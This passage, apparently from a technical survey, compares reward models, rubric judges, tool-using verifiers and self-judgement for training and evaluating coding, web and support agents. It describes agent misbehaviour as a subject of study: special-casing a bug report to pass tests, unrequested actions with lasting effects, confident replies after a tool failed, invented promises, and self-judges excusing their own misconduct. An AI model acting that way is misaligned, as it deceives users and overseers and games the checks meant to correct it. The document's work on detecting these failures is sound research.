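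Comparing A and B can't show whether ranking or calibration caused the collapse, because B was worse at both. B was also trained on one collection of tasks and one outside model's attempts, while A had a mixture of each. Still, the case shows that a reward model can be good at picking the best attempt and still be unsuitable for use in training.

### Adding the learned score to the tests

For the main training experiment, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score s with the project's tests:

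- reward = 1 + s if the tests show that the issue is resolved
- reward = −0.5 + s if the agent does not finish
- reward = s otherwise, when the agent finishes but the tests fail

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a resolved attempt receives between 1 and 2, a finished but wrong attempt between 0 and 1, and an unfinished attempt between −0.5 and 0.5. A resolved attempt therefore never ranks below an unresolved one, though the two can tie at 1. An unfinished attempt can outrank a finished but wrong one because their ranges overlap, as happens in the invented group below.

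| Attempt | s | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved with a general repair | 0.9 | 1.9 | +1.30 |
| Resolved with a special case | 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.63 |
| Finished, tests fail | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.10 |
| Unfinished | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.83 |

With the tests alone, the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. The learned score shifts credit from the special case to the general repair, but training still reinforces the special case because it passed the tests. The overlap may be sensible, since a half-finished good repair can be worth more than a complete bad one, but it also gives the agent less incentive to finish.

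If all four attempts pass, the learned score alone determines the update. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 give advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so training makes the last two attempts less probable even though they passed. This is useful if the score differences reflect real defects and harmful if they are noise.

The ranking guarantee applies to the test results, which may be wrong. A correct repair that fails a narrow test gets a reward of at most 1 and ranks below nearly every patch that passes, including incorrect ones.

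Shum and colleagues trained four versions of a 30-billion-parameter policy, each with a different reward and 16 rollouts per task, and tested them with a single attempt at each task in SWE-bench Verified. The policy trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for the one trained with the tests alone. The policy trained with the learned score alone improved faster at first but ended weaker than the one trained with the combination, probably because it had begun to learn from the reward model's errors. All four policies, including one trained with a deliberately poor reward model, also attempted tasks from other benchmarks.

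| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

A three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is 15 tasks out of 500, and chance alone can move each result by about two points. That gain would be weak evidence by itself, but the combined reward also came first on the other four benchmarks. The harm from the poor reward model is much larger than any of the gains. That model had learned from only 5,000 examples and was about as good as the others at picking the best attempt. But its AUC was also lower, so poor calibration may not be the only cause of the harm.

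A common design bases the reward mainly on tests and uses a learned score for finer distinctions. HERO, Tao and colleagues' system for mathematics, also uses a learned score to separate answers that a rule treats alike, and R2E-Gym had earlier combined tests with a learned scorer to choose among finished repairs. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) describes test feedback as sparse and highly variable but still recommends using it as the main basis for the reward wherever running the tests takes few resources.

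### Reward models that use tools before scoring

A reward model that outputs a one-word verdict can use only the attempt and what it learned in training. It can't look up a fact or redo a calculation. Researchers have therefore trained reward models to gather evidence before scoring. This makes them more like judges, but training on examples with known verdicts still shapes how they score.

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose the better of two long answers after searching Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. They avoided paying annotators by having a language model write a question from a document and answer it twice, once with the document and once without. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one, which gave them about 27,000 training pairs.

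When Hu and colleagues rewarded the model only for its final choice, it stopped searching and guessed. When they rewarded suitable searches whether or not the choice was right, it searched far too much. They settled on giving credit for tool use only when the final choice was correct.

OpenReward chose correctly in 91.3% of cases on three new test sets, while a model without tools reached 68.0% after further training on the same pairs. The test sets were built the same way as the training data, so the better answer in each pair was the one written with a source document, and a search engine is especially useful for recognising that. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, barely above the 78.1% of the best rival, which had no tools. OpenReward was trained on 27,000 examples and the rival on 420,000. OpenReward chooses between answers instead of scoring each one, so a developer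 training a policy on a group of 16 rollouts would have to run many comparisons and convert the wins into scores.

In *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model scores each answer separately, mainly in mathematics. It checks the solution in two directions. The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the one before. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether everything the answer depends on holds, which can expose a forgotten condition in a solution whose steps all look valid. In each direction, the model makes a plan, works through it with up to three Python calls, and gives a verdict of true or false. The score is the average probability of "true" over the two checks.

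On the 500 problems in MATH500, the model chose among 128 answers that another model had written for each problem. It picked a correct answer 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the untrained model it was built from. Without Python, it still reached 77.4%, so the planned checking and the training contributed more than the tool. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is over a reward model that reached only 53.8%. Another reward model, which scores solutions step by step, reached 70.2% and beat the new model on the easier GSM8K problems, 95.4% to 93.3%. On competitive programming problems, the new model reached 70.9%, compared with 57.1% for the untrained model.

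The extra checking takes time. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 8,349 tokens and 323 seconds per assessment when the system ran 128 at once, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for the untrained model. Running only one of the two checks roughly halves the tokens and time. A reward model that doesn't write out its reasoning is much faster. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, theirs assessed a stretch of coding work in 1.1 seconds, while OpenAI's o3 took 17 seconds to mark the same 24 features. Reinforcement learning may need scores for hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so a slow scorer's accuracy may not justify the extra time.

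### Flawed labels, unfamiliar attempts and polished style

Critics of learned reward models point out that the labels often come from the same tests the models are supposed to improve on. If a narrow test rejects a correct repair, as OpenAI found in many benchmark tasks, that repair gets the label NO in SWE-RM's training data. Shum and colleagues reply that they removed tasks where every attempt failed, since an unfair test is often the reason. They also argue that a large, varied data set lets the model learn despite the remaining noise in the labels.

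That reply works for errors that vary between projects. If one project's tests require an odd function name, a model trained on 170 projects is unlikely to learn the name as a mark of quality. The reply works less well for errors that projects share. Tests that check too little let incomplete repairs pass in every project, and the filter doesn't remove those tasks because they have plenty of apparent successes. The results on SWE-bench Verified can't resolve the question either, because they also depend on tests.

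Wang and colleagues took labels from real use instead. They collected about 150,000 segments of work, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it was done, and measured the share of the agent's code that survived in the version the project finally accepted. This label reflects what people chose to keep, but it existed for only 4% of the segments. People also sometimes keep bad code or replace good code for unrelated reasons.

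The same study also gives the clearest evidence for a second objection, that reward models fail on attempts unlike those they learned from. Models trained only on benchmark attempts had AUCs of 0.45 and 0.48 when predicting real outcomes, no better than chance. Even on SWE-bench, using such a model to pick the best of eight attempts gave a success rate 12.3 points lower than picking at random. Training on real-world data alone did not fix the problem. When choosing among four attempts, a model trained only to predict code survival did 7.0 points better than random if the attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 8.1 points worse if they came from Claude Opus 4.5.

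Wang and colleagues addressed this by teaching the reward model more about each attempt. They had o3 mark every segment, including the 96% with no outcome label, for 24 features such as insufficient testing or a misunderstood request, and trained the reward model to predict these marks along with success. The resulting model beat random selection by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. For a pool of eight attempts, four by each agent, the gain was 15.9 points. Some of that larger gain may come from recognising which agent did the work, which would not help in training a single policy. Adding the marks also did not guarantee good selection, since a version trained to predict them along with the exact share of surviving code chose worse than random from the mixed pool.

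The third objection is that a reward model may reward polish. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model without tools compared two answers about foreign influences on Romanian culture. It chose the one with a numbered list because the structure made it clearer, and it did not check the facts in either. OpenReward searched Wikipedia, found support for the other answer and chose that one, which matched the reference label. But its explanation also cited a surface quality, that the answer was "more detailed and specific". Search lets a model check an answer's content, but does not ensure that the model bases its verdict on that content.

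Tests offer firmer protection where they exist. Under SWE-RM's combined reward, a failing attempt can't outscore a passing one, however professional it looks. Style can affect only the order among attempts with the same test result and between finished and unfinished failures. For tasks without tests, developers can check whether style affects the scores by rewriting attempts in a plainer or more polished style without changing the substance.

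## The case for a model's judgement, including the agent's own

Suppose the coding agent repairs the refund function and then, without being asked, emails every customer who ever returned an item. All the tests pass. A developer who foresaw this danger could write a check that forbids emails, but that check would miss an agent that closed old support tickets instead. A learned reward model might catch such behaviour if its training data held enough labelled examples. A model judge needs only an instruction, such as "the agent must not do anything with lasting effects that the user didn't ask for".

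Developers who favour judges argue that much of what matters about an action is easy to describe but hard to check with a program, such as whether the user requested a change or whether a reply is tactful. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, give examples from web tasks. Someone who wants a restaurant table probably doesn't mind which booking site the agent uses, and most people would accept $5.95 rounded to $6 but not a warranty they didn't request. A judge can apply such distinctions to purchases that nobody anticipated, and if a shop changes its policy, the developer can edit a sentence in the judge's instructions instead of relabelling examples.

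### Turning a verdict into a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a mark, say from 1 to 10, and rescale it to between 0 and 1. But marks tend to bunch together. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that a judge using a scale of 1 to 5 may give 3 repeatedly. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary judge gave two attempts the same mark in about 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. Ties leave a best-of-K choice to chance and give group-relative training no difference in score to learn from.

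Kwok and colleagues reduce ties by using information that an ordinary judge throws away. Before a language model prints a mark, it assigns a probability to every possible mark, and normally only the most probable one survives. Their method averages over all of them:

score = Σ P(mark g) × g.

Suppose the judge gives one patch a 60% probability of a 5, 30% of a 4 and 10% of a 3, and gives another patch 50%, 20% and 30%. An ordinary judge reports only the most likely score, which is 5 for both. Averaging the scores weighted by their probabilities gives 4.5 and 4.2, so the first patch ranks higher.

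In one of Kwok and colleagues' cases, two agents had each rewritten a slow database query. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results, while the other tested its version only on a new database it had created. The judge's assessment mentioned this difference, but in mild terms such as "slightly cleaner". The researchers scored this pair 100 times with each method.

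| Scoring method | Right attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable mark, scale of 1–5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over marks, scale of 1–5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over marks, scale of 1–20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ties disappeared, but many became wrong rankings. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have put the right attempt ahead about 56 times in 100, so averaging helped, but less than a comparison with the original 12 correct rankings suggests. On a wider sample from Terminal-Bench, the method ranked pairs correctly 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with the average of sixteen. Repeating the evaluation reduces random variation but can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

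When the method chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5, it raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have given 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the method chose among one attempt each by three different agents and reached 78.2%. The agents averaged 76.1% on their own, but the best of them scored 76.8%, so the method added only 1.4 points over always using that agent.

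A judge can also compare two attempts directly, so it doesn't have to keep a consistent scale across tasks. Kwok and colleagues turn two rescaled scores into a preference with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. However, judges often favour an attempt because of its position in the prompt, and the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 120 for a group of 16 rollouts.

Their tournament deals with both. It first arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in each position. It then compares every attempt with the few that did best. With two leaders, 16 attempts need 45 comparisons.

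### A rubric for the refund function

In the rubrics that Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, use for code, each criterion has a weight w of 3 (must have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have). The judge marks it s = 1 if the patch meets it and s = 0 if not, and the score is

S = Σ w·s / Σ w.

Here is a four-item rubric for the refund function, with invented marks for three patches. The general repair also reformats an unrelated file. The special case returns 90 only for the jacket order in the bug report. The even split takes half the coupon off each item, so it refunds $94.

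| Criterion | Weight | General repair | Special case | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund deducts the item's proportional share of any coupon | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The patch has no special case for the reported order and leaves the tests alone | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Orders without a coupon still get the right refund | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the refund function changes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 8/9 = 0.89 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

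A test of the jacket order accepts both the general repair and the special case, while the rubric clearly separates them. But the rubric also gives two-thirds of the marks to a patch that pays out the wrong amount, because the patch's marks on the other three criteria offset its failure on the most important one.

Rao and Callison-Burch allow negative weights for things an agent should avoid. If the developer adds "the agent sent a real refund while testing" with a weight of −4, an agent that wrote the general repair but also sent a refund drops to (8 − 4)/9, or 0.44. A judge that reads only the final patch can't tell whether the agent sent one. Their software therefore lets a judge answer "cannot assess", and the developer decides how to score that answer. If the judge can't tell whether orders without a coupon still work, leaving out that criterion gives the general repair 6/7, or 0.86,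 while counting it as a failure gives 6/9, or 0.67.

The judge can also combine the criteria into one mark itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the weighted sum with a single mark from 1 to 10 by a judge given the whole rubric, using each as the reward to train a small model to answer medical and science questions. The single mark worked best overall. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, it beat a mark given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. The weighted sum makes it easier to see why an answer lost points. Using one fixed list of generic criteria for every question did worse than writing a rubric for each question.

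Some of the HealthBench gain may come from the similarity between training and test, since both used rubrics and had GPT-4o mini mark the answers. This concern doesn't apply to the 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Neither result is about agents' actions.

A rubric doesn't remove a model judge's biases. On 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash scored replies 0.17 too high on average, although it ranked them well. It recognised only 14% of the replies that were too long. They also had it mark chemistry students' answers against a rubric, and it agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of the criteria, or 80.7% with five worked examples in the prompt. A much smaller and older model trained on the graders' labels had reached 86.8%. A model judge doesn't need such labels, which is most useful when nobody has collected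 any.

### A judge for web agents

Writing instructions for a model judge can take a lot of work. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier to judge agents that work on websites. It has about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts, which an expert refined over three weeks and 32 experiments. Better rubrics alone accounted for roughly half of the improvement in its agreement with people.

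The system writes the rubric from the task before it sees what the agent did, because a model that writes and marks the rubric in one step tends to invent criteria that suit the agent's behaviour. Rosset and colleagues also remove requirements that the user never stated, and they keep the criteria independent so that one early mistake doesn't lose the agent points repeatedly. Some criteria are conditional. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, only one of the two criteria should count.

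Next, the system rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant few for each. Older judges either viewed dozens of screenshots at once or only the last ones, and could miss a mistake in the middle of a long run. The system scores the rubric twice, first from the record of the agent's actions and then with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims. In a task to buy a face wash that a magazine recommended, this revealed that the agent had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron". The system also checks separately for side effects, such as an unrequested item in the basket, because no rubric written in advance can list them all.

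The result is two marks. The *process* mark is the share of available points the agent earned on the criteria that apply. The *outcome* mark is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Suppose an agent finds the right scarf but can't buy it because the site demands a login the user never supplied. It gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. If it buys the scarf with an unwanted warranty, it almost always fails on outcome and loses part of its process mark. Out-of-stock goods and login walls don't lower the process mark, but giving up after one attempt does.

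Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome marks with human verdicts on 140 runs labelled in-house and 106 labelled by an outside firm. Each cell of the table gives the in-house result first. The table shows two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their original models and with the newer one that the Universal Verifier uses.

| Judge and model | Wrong runs accepted | Right runs rejected |
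|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

Rosset and colleagues report that false positives fell from over 30% to between 1% and 8%. Much of that drop comes from the newer model, since the older judges accepted 7% to 28% of the wrong runs when they used it too. The design still made a clear difference. The 8% is the better guide to new tasks, because the expert had used the in-house runs during development.

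However, the Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of the runs that people accepted. This may suit a developer who wants a trustworthy success rate, but false rejections do more harm in training.

Some of the disagreements may be the humans' mistakes. After reading the system's reasons, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure because they had missed something. A confident explanation may have swayed a few of them. Even so, the system agreed with the human verdicts about as well as the annotators had agreed with each other before seeing its reasons.

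The stricter standard makes a large difference to published results. On the WebVoyager benchmark, GPT-5 succeeds in 90.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

### A rubric from an agent that reads the code

The judge in *OpenComputer* also had only screenshots to go on when it did worse than program checks. For code, a judge can have better evidence. Raghavendra and colleagues had an agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, explore a project before writing the rubric. Its criteria then name the class and method that the patch should add, whereas a model that skips this step writes criteria such as "targets code paths handling relational operators". GPT-5 then marked each patch against about 20 criteria without running any code.

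They tested the rubrics on 16 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Verified, by two agents of different strength.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Direct verdict by GPT-5 | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric closed more than half of the gap between a random and a perfect choice. It cost about 29 cents per problem, compared with 52 cents for the model-written tests. Reading the project accounted for 4.0 points of the weaker agent's result and 1.4 points of the stronger agent's. As with SWE-RM, success meant passing the project's own tests, so the result doesn't support replacing them.

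The rubrics were sometimes stricter than those tests, and Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasons in a sample of 100 problems. Where the tests accepted a patch but the rubric scored it below 0.7, 54% of the failed criteria identified substantive problems, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or at odds with the task. No person checked this classification, but the scores for human-written fixes also suggest that the rubrics were too prescriptive. Those fixes averaged only 0.82 against Sonnet's rubrics, and they lost points mainly because the rubrics required a particular place or size for the edit, a problem they share with narrow tests.

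The experiment used rubrics only to choose among finished patches. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training with rubrics to later work and expect reward hacking to be one difficulty.

### What a judge sees and what it is asked

A judge's instructions can't make up for missing evidence. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk that handles refunds. The procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the returns policy, check eligibility, pay or escalate, and reply. One program follows this procedure perfectly, and another inserts a single fault at a known step of a perfect run. This produced 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six faults, with labels that are correct by construction.

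Mohammadi tried five scorers, called judges in the study. The first is a program check with eight rules. The second is a language model with 14 billion parameters that reads only the customer's request and the final reply. The third uses the same model but shows it every step of the run and instructs it to check each one. The fourth repeats that step-by-step check and takes a majority vote over three passes. The fifth does the step-by-step check with a model of 8 billion parameters.

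The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged 33% of the clean ones. Four of the faults don't change the reply. For example, if the agent refunds the right amount without checking eligibility, the customer gets the same message. The judge had no evidence of these four faults, yet it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs, depending on the fault. It was flagging certain replies whether or not the run was faulty, including 13 of the 17 clean refunds at full price.

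Mohammadi therefore recommends comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

The result is zero for the four hidden faults. A developer who measured only the share of faults caught would think the judge has an ability it lacks.

The same model did far better when it checked each step, and its weaknesses only partly overlapped with those of the rules. Neither the model's step checks nor the rules raised a false alarm on the 100 clean runs.

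| Inserted fault | Reply changes | Caught by the rules | Caught by the step-by-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 0% | 100% |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product code | No | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 100% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 100% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 96% |
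| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% | 18% |

The rules missed two faults completely because none of them checks the reply or the order of the steps. Mohammadi later wrote a rule for the order of steps. It caught all 50 ordering faults, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. The judge caught the ordering fault using the written procedure.

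The judge's failure to catch invented promises is more surprising, because a judge should be better than code at checking prose. In one run, the reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription, which appeared nowhere in the records. The judge went through all six steps and concluded, with a confidence of 0.92, that the agent had followed the procedure correctly. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time and the other three once in 42 runs.

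Instructing the judge to assess only the reply, even though it could see every step, lowered its paired discrimination on the hidden faults from 1.00 to 0.69. The smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Both models are small by current standards and the support desk is artificial, so the percentages won't carry over to other settings, but the zero for hidden faults will hold for any judge that sees only the request and the reply.

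### Letting the agent judge itself

Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk for 60 episodes and then judge its own work step by step. The program checks found 13 bad runs, all of which stopped too early. The model flagged six of them. In the seven it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that made the issue sound resolved. The same judge had caught 44 of 50 inserted early stops in a parallel test. Perhaps the model judged its own replies too leniently, or perhaps these early stops were harder for any judge to spot than the inserted ones.

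Despite such results, self-judgement has advantages. It needs no second model, which saves memory and money. The agent has already read the files and the user's messages, which a developer would have to pass to an outside judge. A judge that shares the policy's weights may also get better at judging as the policy gets better at acting, while a fixed judge may fall behind.

The argument from context is weaker than it looks, because the context includes the agent's own justifications. In its coding tool, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the judge, and Raghavendra and colleagues show their judge only the final patch for a similar reason. Even the self-judging system described below deletes the agent's reasoning before the judge reads the run.

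The best-known objection is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites work from 2024 which found that language models can recognise their own text, and that the better they recognise it, the more they favour it. That work used pairs of finished responses, not agents' runs. A model might also favour its own output because the output is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that use tasks with checkable answers to distinguish this from bias. It also describes studies in which judges favoured models of the same family, even when following a rubric.

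*GAUGE* (2026) measured how much judges of task-handling agents favour their own model family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and the gap between the two judges was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. This figure can't show whether Opus scored Claude agents too high or GPT-5.5 scored them too low. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

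*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents break rules in pursuit of a goal, and directly compares self-judgement with outside judgement. Four models marked their own runs and each other's for misconduct, using the same rubric and prompt, and the final score was the median mark. The study recalculated the score without the self-judge for all 318 runs in which a model had marked its own work. Every verdict that changed went from "safe" to "misaligned", because the model had marked its own misconduct as less serious than most of the other judges did.

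This kind of leniency is a serious problem when people use a score to decide whether to allow an action, or which company's agent is better. It matters less in training, where all the rollouts in a group come from the same policy and may benefit equally. But the judge still has to tell better attempts from worse ones, which GPT-5.2-Codex could barely do in the study by Kaddour and colleagues.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, therefore give the self-judge a narrower job. The project's tests decide whether each attempt passes. The policy then compares pairs of attempts with the same test result, names the better one and states whether its preference is slight, clear or strong. Among failed attempts, it looks for progress, such as finding the right part of the code. A formula turns the comparisons into a number q between −1 and 1, with attempts near the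 middle set to 0, and the reward is

reward = test result + a·q,

where the test result is 1 or 0. In the main experiment, a is 0.15 for failures and 0 for passes, so no failed attempt can come near a passing one.

Suppose all four attempts at the refund function fail, and the comparisons give q values of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The rewards are then 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15 instead of four zeros, and the GRPO advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Because GRPO rescales the rewards, the low value of a does not limit the effect of a bad verdict in a group like this. A variant that compares each reward with the average of the others, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives advantages of +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2.

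Wu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way and compared them with models trained on tests alone. On SWE-bench Verified, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of the problems, compared with 32.1% for its tests-only counterpart, and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 35.5%, compared with 34.4%. The gains are small, but they appeared at both model sizes and on two other benchmarks, and random bonuses of the same magnitude did not reproduce them.

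However, the self-judge had one large advantage because, while comparing the attempts, it had access to the reference patch for the bug, which the policy never has when it acts. The patch can help it detect a misreading of the task that it might otherwise repeat, such as the one about the 30-day returns rule.

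## Giving each criterion to the scorer that can check it

One way to combine scorers is to split an assessment into criteria and send each one to a single suitable scorer. For the refund function, a program would check that the jacket order returns $90, and a judge would decide whether the code comment explains the rule clearly. Developers who favour this division argue that it is wasteful to use a judge to compare 90 with 94 when a line of code can do it. A program can't, however, establish that the comment is clear by searching it for the word "coupon".

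Dividing the criteria this way also makes a low score easy to trace, since each criterion gets one verdict from one scorer. But if a criterion is assigned to the wrong scorer, there is no second scorer to correct the verdict.

### Routing chat answers to separate checks

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents RewardAgent, a system of this kind for chat answers. It starts from ArmoRM, a learned reward model, and adds checks for two things such models often miss, factual errors and failures to follow instructions such as "use at most 100 words".

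A language model, called the *router*, reads the user's request and a short description of each available check, then picks the checks that apply. For example, it picks a fact check for a history question and a form check for a request for a twelve-line poem. Skipping irrelevant checks saves computation and keeps their errors out of the score.

To check factuality, a model compares two answers at a time. It lists the factual claims on which they differ, writes queries about those differences, gathers evidence and scores each answer. If both answers date a treaty to 1648 but name different signatories, the model checks only the signatories. This takes far fewer queries than verifying every claim, but it can't catch an error that both answers share.

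For the instruction check, a model extracts the requirements that code can test, such as length, format and keywords, and writes a short Python program for each. If a program crashes, the model uses the error message to rewrite the program. Each program returns 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and the check's score is the average of these results. If the model misreads a requirement, its program will test the wrong thing even if it runs without errors.

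RewardAgent then adds the scores from the selected checks to ArmoRM's score, all with a weight of 1.

Peng and colleagues measured how often RewardAgent picked the better of two answers on three benchmarks. With the small model GPT-4o mini running the checks, it averaged 72.5%, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini as an ordinary judge. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, reached 69.1% as a judge. The instruction check helped most when the worse answer broke just one requirement, raising accuracy from ArmoRM's 59.5% to 78.0%.

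Adding a second model's opinion doesn't explain the gain. Peng and colleagues replaced each check with a single overall score from the same language model. Replacing the factuality check lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, which includes pairs with subtle factual errors, from 73.1% to 54.0%. Replacing the instruction check lowered accuracy on the instruction benchmark from 75.5% to 60.4%. Each replacement made little difference to accuracy on the other benchmark.

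However, only the instruction check uses code to reach its verdict. The factuality check is a model judge that answers a narrow question, and by default its evidence comes from the model's own memory. Giving it a search engine lowered the average to 70.3%, perhaps because the search returned irrelevant material.

When a weak model acted as the router, its mistakes substantially lowered scoring accuracy. Peng and colleagues compared the router's choices with an ideal assignment, in which the factual benchmarks always got the factuality check and the instruction benchmark always got the instruction check. The ideal assignment raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by two to four points. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, it raised accuracy from 66.4% to 79.5% on RM-Bench and from 52.9% to 73.1% on JudgeBench, a test of knowledge. With the correct checks, Llama outscored GPT-4o mini on both benchmarks, so most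 of its apparent weakness as a scorer came from choosing the wrong checks.

### Letting an agent choose or build the scorer

RewardAgent's developers fixed the list of checks in advance. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an agent that adds scorers to a library during training. The agent reads a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, then decides whether any scorer in the library suits the task. If none does, it adds one. For open-ended tasks, it searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models, for a small reward model and writes code to run it. For mathematics and programming, it considers up to five designs for a program check and writes the most promising one.

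A new scorer must pass a review before it joins the library. The review runs newly written program checks, but for a downloaded reward model it only compares the agent's description with the model's documentation. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on this documentation, so a reward model whose documentation is outdated or dishonest could be selected.

A separate test of selection used 400 questions, each with one good answer and three worse ones. For each question, the agent chose which of 50 reward models it expected to recognise the good answer. With GPT-5.1 making the choice, the selected model succeeded on 90.4% of the questions, compared with 87.2% for the best single reward model. A perfect choice would have reached 93.5%, so selection gained about 13 questions out of a possible 25. Averaging the scores of all 50 models succeeded on only 51.5%, though some of that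 drop may come from mixing scores on different scales.

Feng and colleagues also used the system to train two policies on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The policies averaged 41.7 and 47.2 points across the test benchmarks, compared with 39.9 and 45.9 when GPT-5 judged every answer. The gains are small, but the system used about 24 million GPT-5 tokens instead of 120 million, and a quarter of the computing time.

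Even a simple check can be useful. In the comparison, training a policy with any one of three learned reward models alone reduced its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32% to 0%. The instructions asked for a particular marker before the final answer, but the policy had learned to use another benchmark's format everywhere. A program could have detected the missing marker from the first training step.

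### Turning a rule into facts and a proof

Some criteria combine several conditions, and a judge can read each condition correctly but combine them wrongly. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, therefore use a model to establish the facts and a logic solver to combine them. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, and if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the arrival day. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The system assesses the trip in four steps:

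1. A model breaks the request into *atomic facts*, such as the total cost, the arrival date and the check-in date.
2. Ordinary code reads the facts that are already in structured fields, such as prices. A model supplies the others by answering narrow questions, and for each question it sees only the relevant part of the trajectory.
3. The system writes the facts and the user's rules in Dafny, a programming language designed for proving that code meets a specification.
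4. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, determines whether the rules hold.

The budget rule holds because 750 is no more than 800. The date rule fails because the hotel booking starts before the flight arrives, so the verdict is "unsafe".

The proof covers only the formula, which may differ from what the user asked for. In this example, the user wanted the hotel stay to start on the arrival day, but the formula only requires check-in on or after that day. A hotel booked from 18 March would provably satisfy the formula but leave the traveller without a room for two nights.

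A wrong fact does the same kind of damage. In another case, the user asks an agent to read a briefing and summarise its three most contentious dilemmas. The tool that opens the file returns an error, but the agent writes a confident memo anyway. One of the system's formulas for this kind of behaviour is

deceptive = the tool failed AND the agent gave a substantive answer AND it disclosed no problem.

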